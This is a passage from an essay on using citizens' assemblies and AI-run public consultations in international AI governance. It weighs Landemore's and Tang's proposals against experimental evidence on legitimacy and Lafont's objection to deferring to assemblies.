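Hélène Landemore, a Yale political theorist who has long defended citizens' assemblies, suggests in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that the public be asked through AI platforms. She would prefer a slower, in-person process but fears there may not be time for one. ChatGPT alone has about a billion monthly users, and in 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries within a week.

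Landemore's plan has three tiers. Within months, chatbots would ask people what they want AI to do, what it should never do and who should govern it, and AI models would draft a statement that most respondents could accept. People would then discuss and correct the draft together online. Finally, local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would feed into a global assembly that could approve, amend or replace the text. Landemore thinks the UN should convene the global assembly, so that companies do not end up owning a process they started.

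She acknowledges serious problems. Users of these platforms may not be representative of humanity, and the laboratories would control the models that summarised their answers. She cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 leading models with survey respondents in 88 countries and found that some models were more secular or individualist than any society surveyed. She would use several models, so that people could check a record of where they disagreed, and would report results by region instead of averaging them.

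These safeguards would help with the summary, but they do nothing for people who never took part. A billion users are about one-eighth of humanity, and adding more users does not correct the bias if people who are offline or refuse to use AI have different views. Landemore replies that early democratic constitutions also excluded people, including women, and that later generations corrected them instead of throwing them out. That is a reason to let a flawed text develop, but little reason to give the first draft authority over the people it left out, since women had to fight for decades to correct those constitutions.

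Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, have since proposed a different use for an assembly. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) compares the race to build AI to a *stag hunt*, a game in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but each can catch a hare alone. Suppose slowing down is worth 4 to a country if its rival also slows down and 0 if the rival does not, while racing is worth 3 either way. The country should slow down only if it is more than 75% sure that its rival will too.

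Landemore and Tang think that outside evaluators could supply some of this assurance, but that those hired by the laboratories cannot reassure a rival government. They want an assembly independent of both laboratories and governments to act as a credible witness. Its members could hardly inspect a training run themselves, so they would depend on the evaluators for facts. But they could question the evaluators in public and say whether the answers were convincing. Washington and Beijing might both trust that judgment more than each other's word.

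### Whether outsiders accept the result

Assemblies can only help a negotiation win acceptance if people outside them care how decisions are made, and experiments suggest that people do, to some extent. In *Institutional Sources of Legitimacy for International Organisations* (2019), Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg ran a survey experiment in four countries, varying what respondents read about the procedures and performance of international bodies dealing with the economy, security and climate. Both procedures and performance affected how legitimate respondents thought the bodies were. In an experiment by Bernauer and Gampfer (2013), people thought climate negotiations were more legitimate when told that civil society was involved.

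However, results may matter more than procedures. In *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, Esaiasson and colleagues found across many experiments that whether people liked a decision was by far the strongest influence on whether they accepted it. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey on AI, respondents likewise cared much more about what the rules aimed to achieve than about who wrote them.

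Pow, van Dijk and Marien, in *It's Not Just the Taking Part That Counts* (2020), found that people who saw an assembly's members as like themselves tended to consider it more legitimate. This supports stratification, although the link could partly arise because people who already approve of assemblies more readily see themselves in the members. Resemblance may also be harder to see at a global assembly, where a Swiss farmer might find almost no one similar.

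An assembly can also reduce support for the political system. Van Dijk and Lefevere (2023) surveyed 3,102 people in Belgium for *Can the Use of Minipublics Backfire?*, comparing decisions made with an assembly's advice to decisions politicians made in the usual way. Support tended to be higher if the government adopted all the assembly's recommendations, but lower if it rejected them. A UN forum might therefore lose more trust by ignoring citizens' advice than by not asking for it.

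These experiments measure whether people perceive an assembly as legitimate. Organisers can learn from them how to win acceptance, but an assembly might also win acceptance if its organiser had secretly rigged the choice of experts. Whether an assembly has a right to decide, and whether anyone ought to defer to it, are separate moral questions.

### Lafont's objection

The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues in *Democracy Without Shortcuts* (2020) that citizens should not have to defer to an assembly. If its recommendations became law, everyone outside it would have to obey people whose reasoning they had not followed and whom they could not remove. She calls this *blind deference*. Voters also leave decisions to politicians, but they can choose a party whose aims they know and vote against it at the next election.

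Lafont thinks the appeal to a representative sample fails because deliberation changes the members' minds. Suppose 60% of the public think laboratories should disclose incidents at once, and a random assembly starts out with the same split. After hearing from security experts, 70% of its members favour a delay, so the assembly no longer reflects what the public thinks. Defenders of the assembly say it now reflects what the public would think if it knew more, but a citizen who still wants immediate disclosure has little reason to accept this. The other 30% of members heard the same evidence and were not persuaded, and she cannot tell which side she would have joined.

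She might reasonably take the result as a reason to look at the evidence again. Lafont would welcome that, since she objects to assemblies that replace public debate, not to those that improve it. In her view, assemblies can challenge majority opinion or draw attention to an issue politicians have neglected, as long as the wider public has to be persuaded before anything becomes binding.

Ireland's citizens' assembly recommended liberalising the abortion law, a parliamentary committee examined the proposal, and in 2018 voters approved removing the constitutional ban by 66% to 34%. In the German-speaking part of Belgium, a permanent council of citizens chosen by lot sets the questions for new assemblies, and the regional parliament must explain its reasons if it rejects their recommendations. The French government had no firm duty to answer its 150-member climate convention. President Macron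 promised to pass on nearly all the convention's proposals, but the government weakened or dropped many of them, and the members rated its response at 3.3 out of 10.

Lafont's case against giving a citizens' assembly the final decision is even stronger for a global assembly on AI, because no global referendum could confirm its recommendations. But her objection does not apply to an assembly that only sets agendas and demands answers. Such an assembly would not take decisions away from citizens, who already have little part in international AI talks. A larger danger is that governments would present the recommendations they liked as the voice of humanity and use them to bypass their own parliaments.

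Governments negotiating the incident registry could guard against this by publishing a written answer to every recommendation before they adopted the text, and by sending the recommendations they rejected to their parliaments. The assembly's members could then say publicly whether the answers addressed their reasons. An Australian patient would still have no vote on how long a laboratory could keep an incident secret, but before the next election she would know which recommendations her government had rejected and why.
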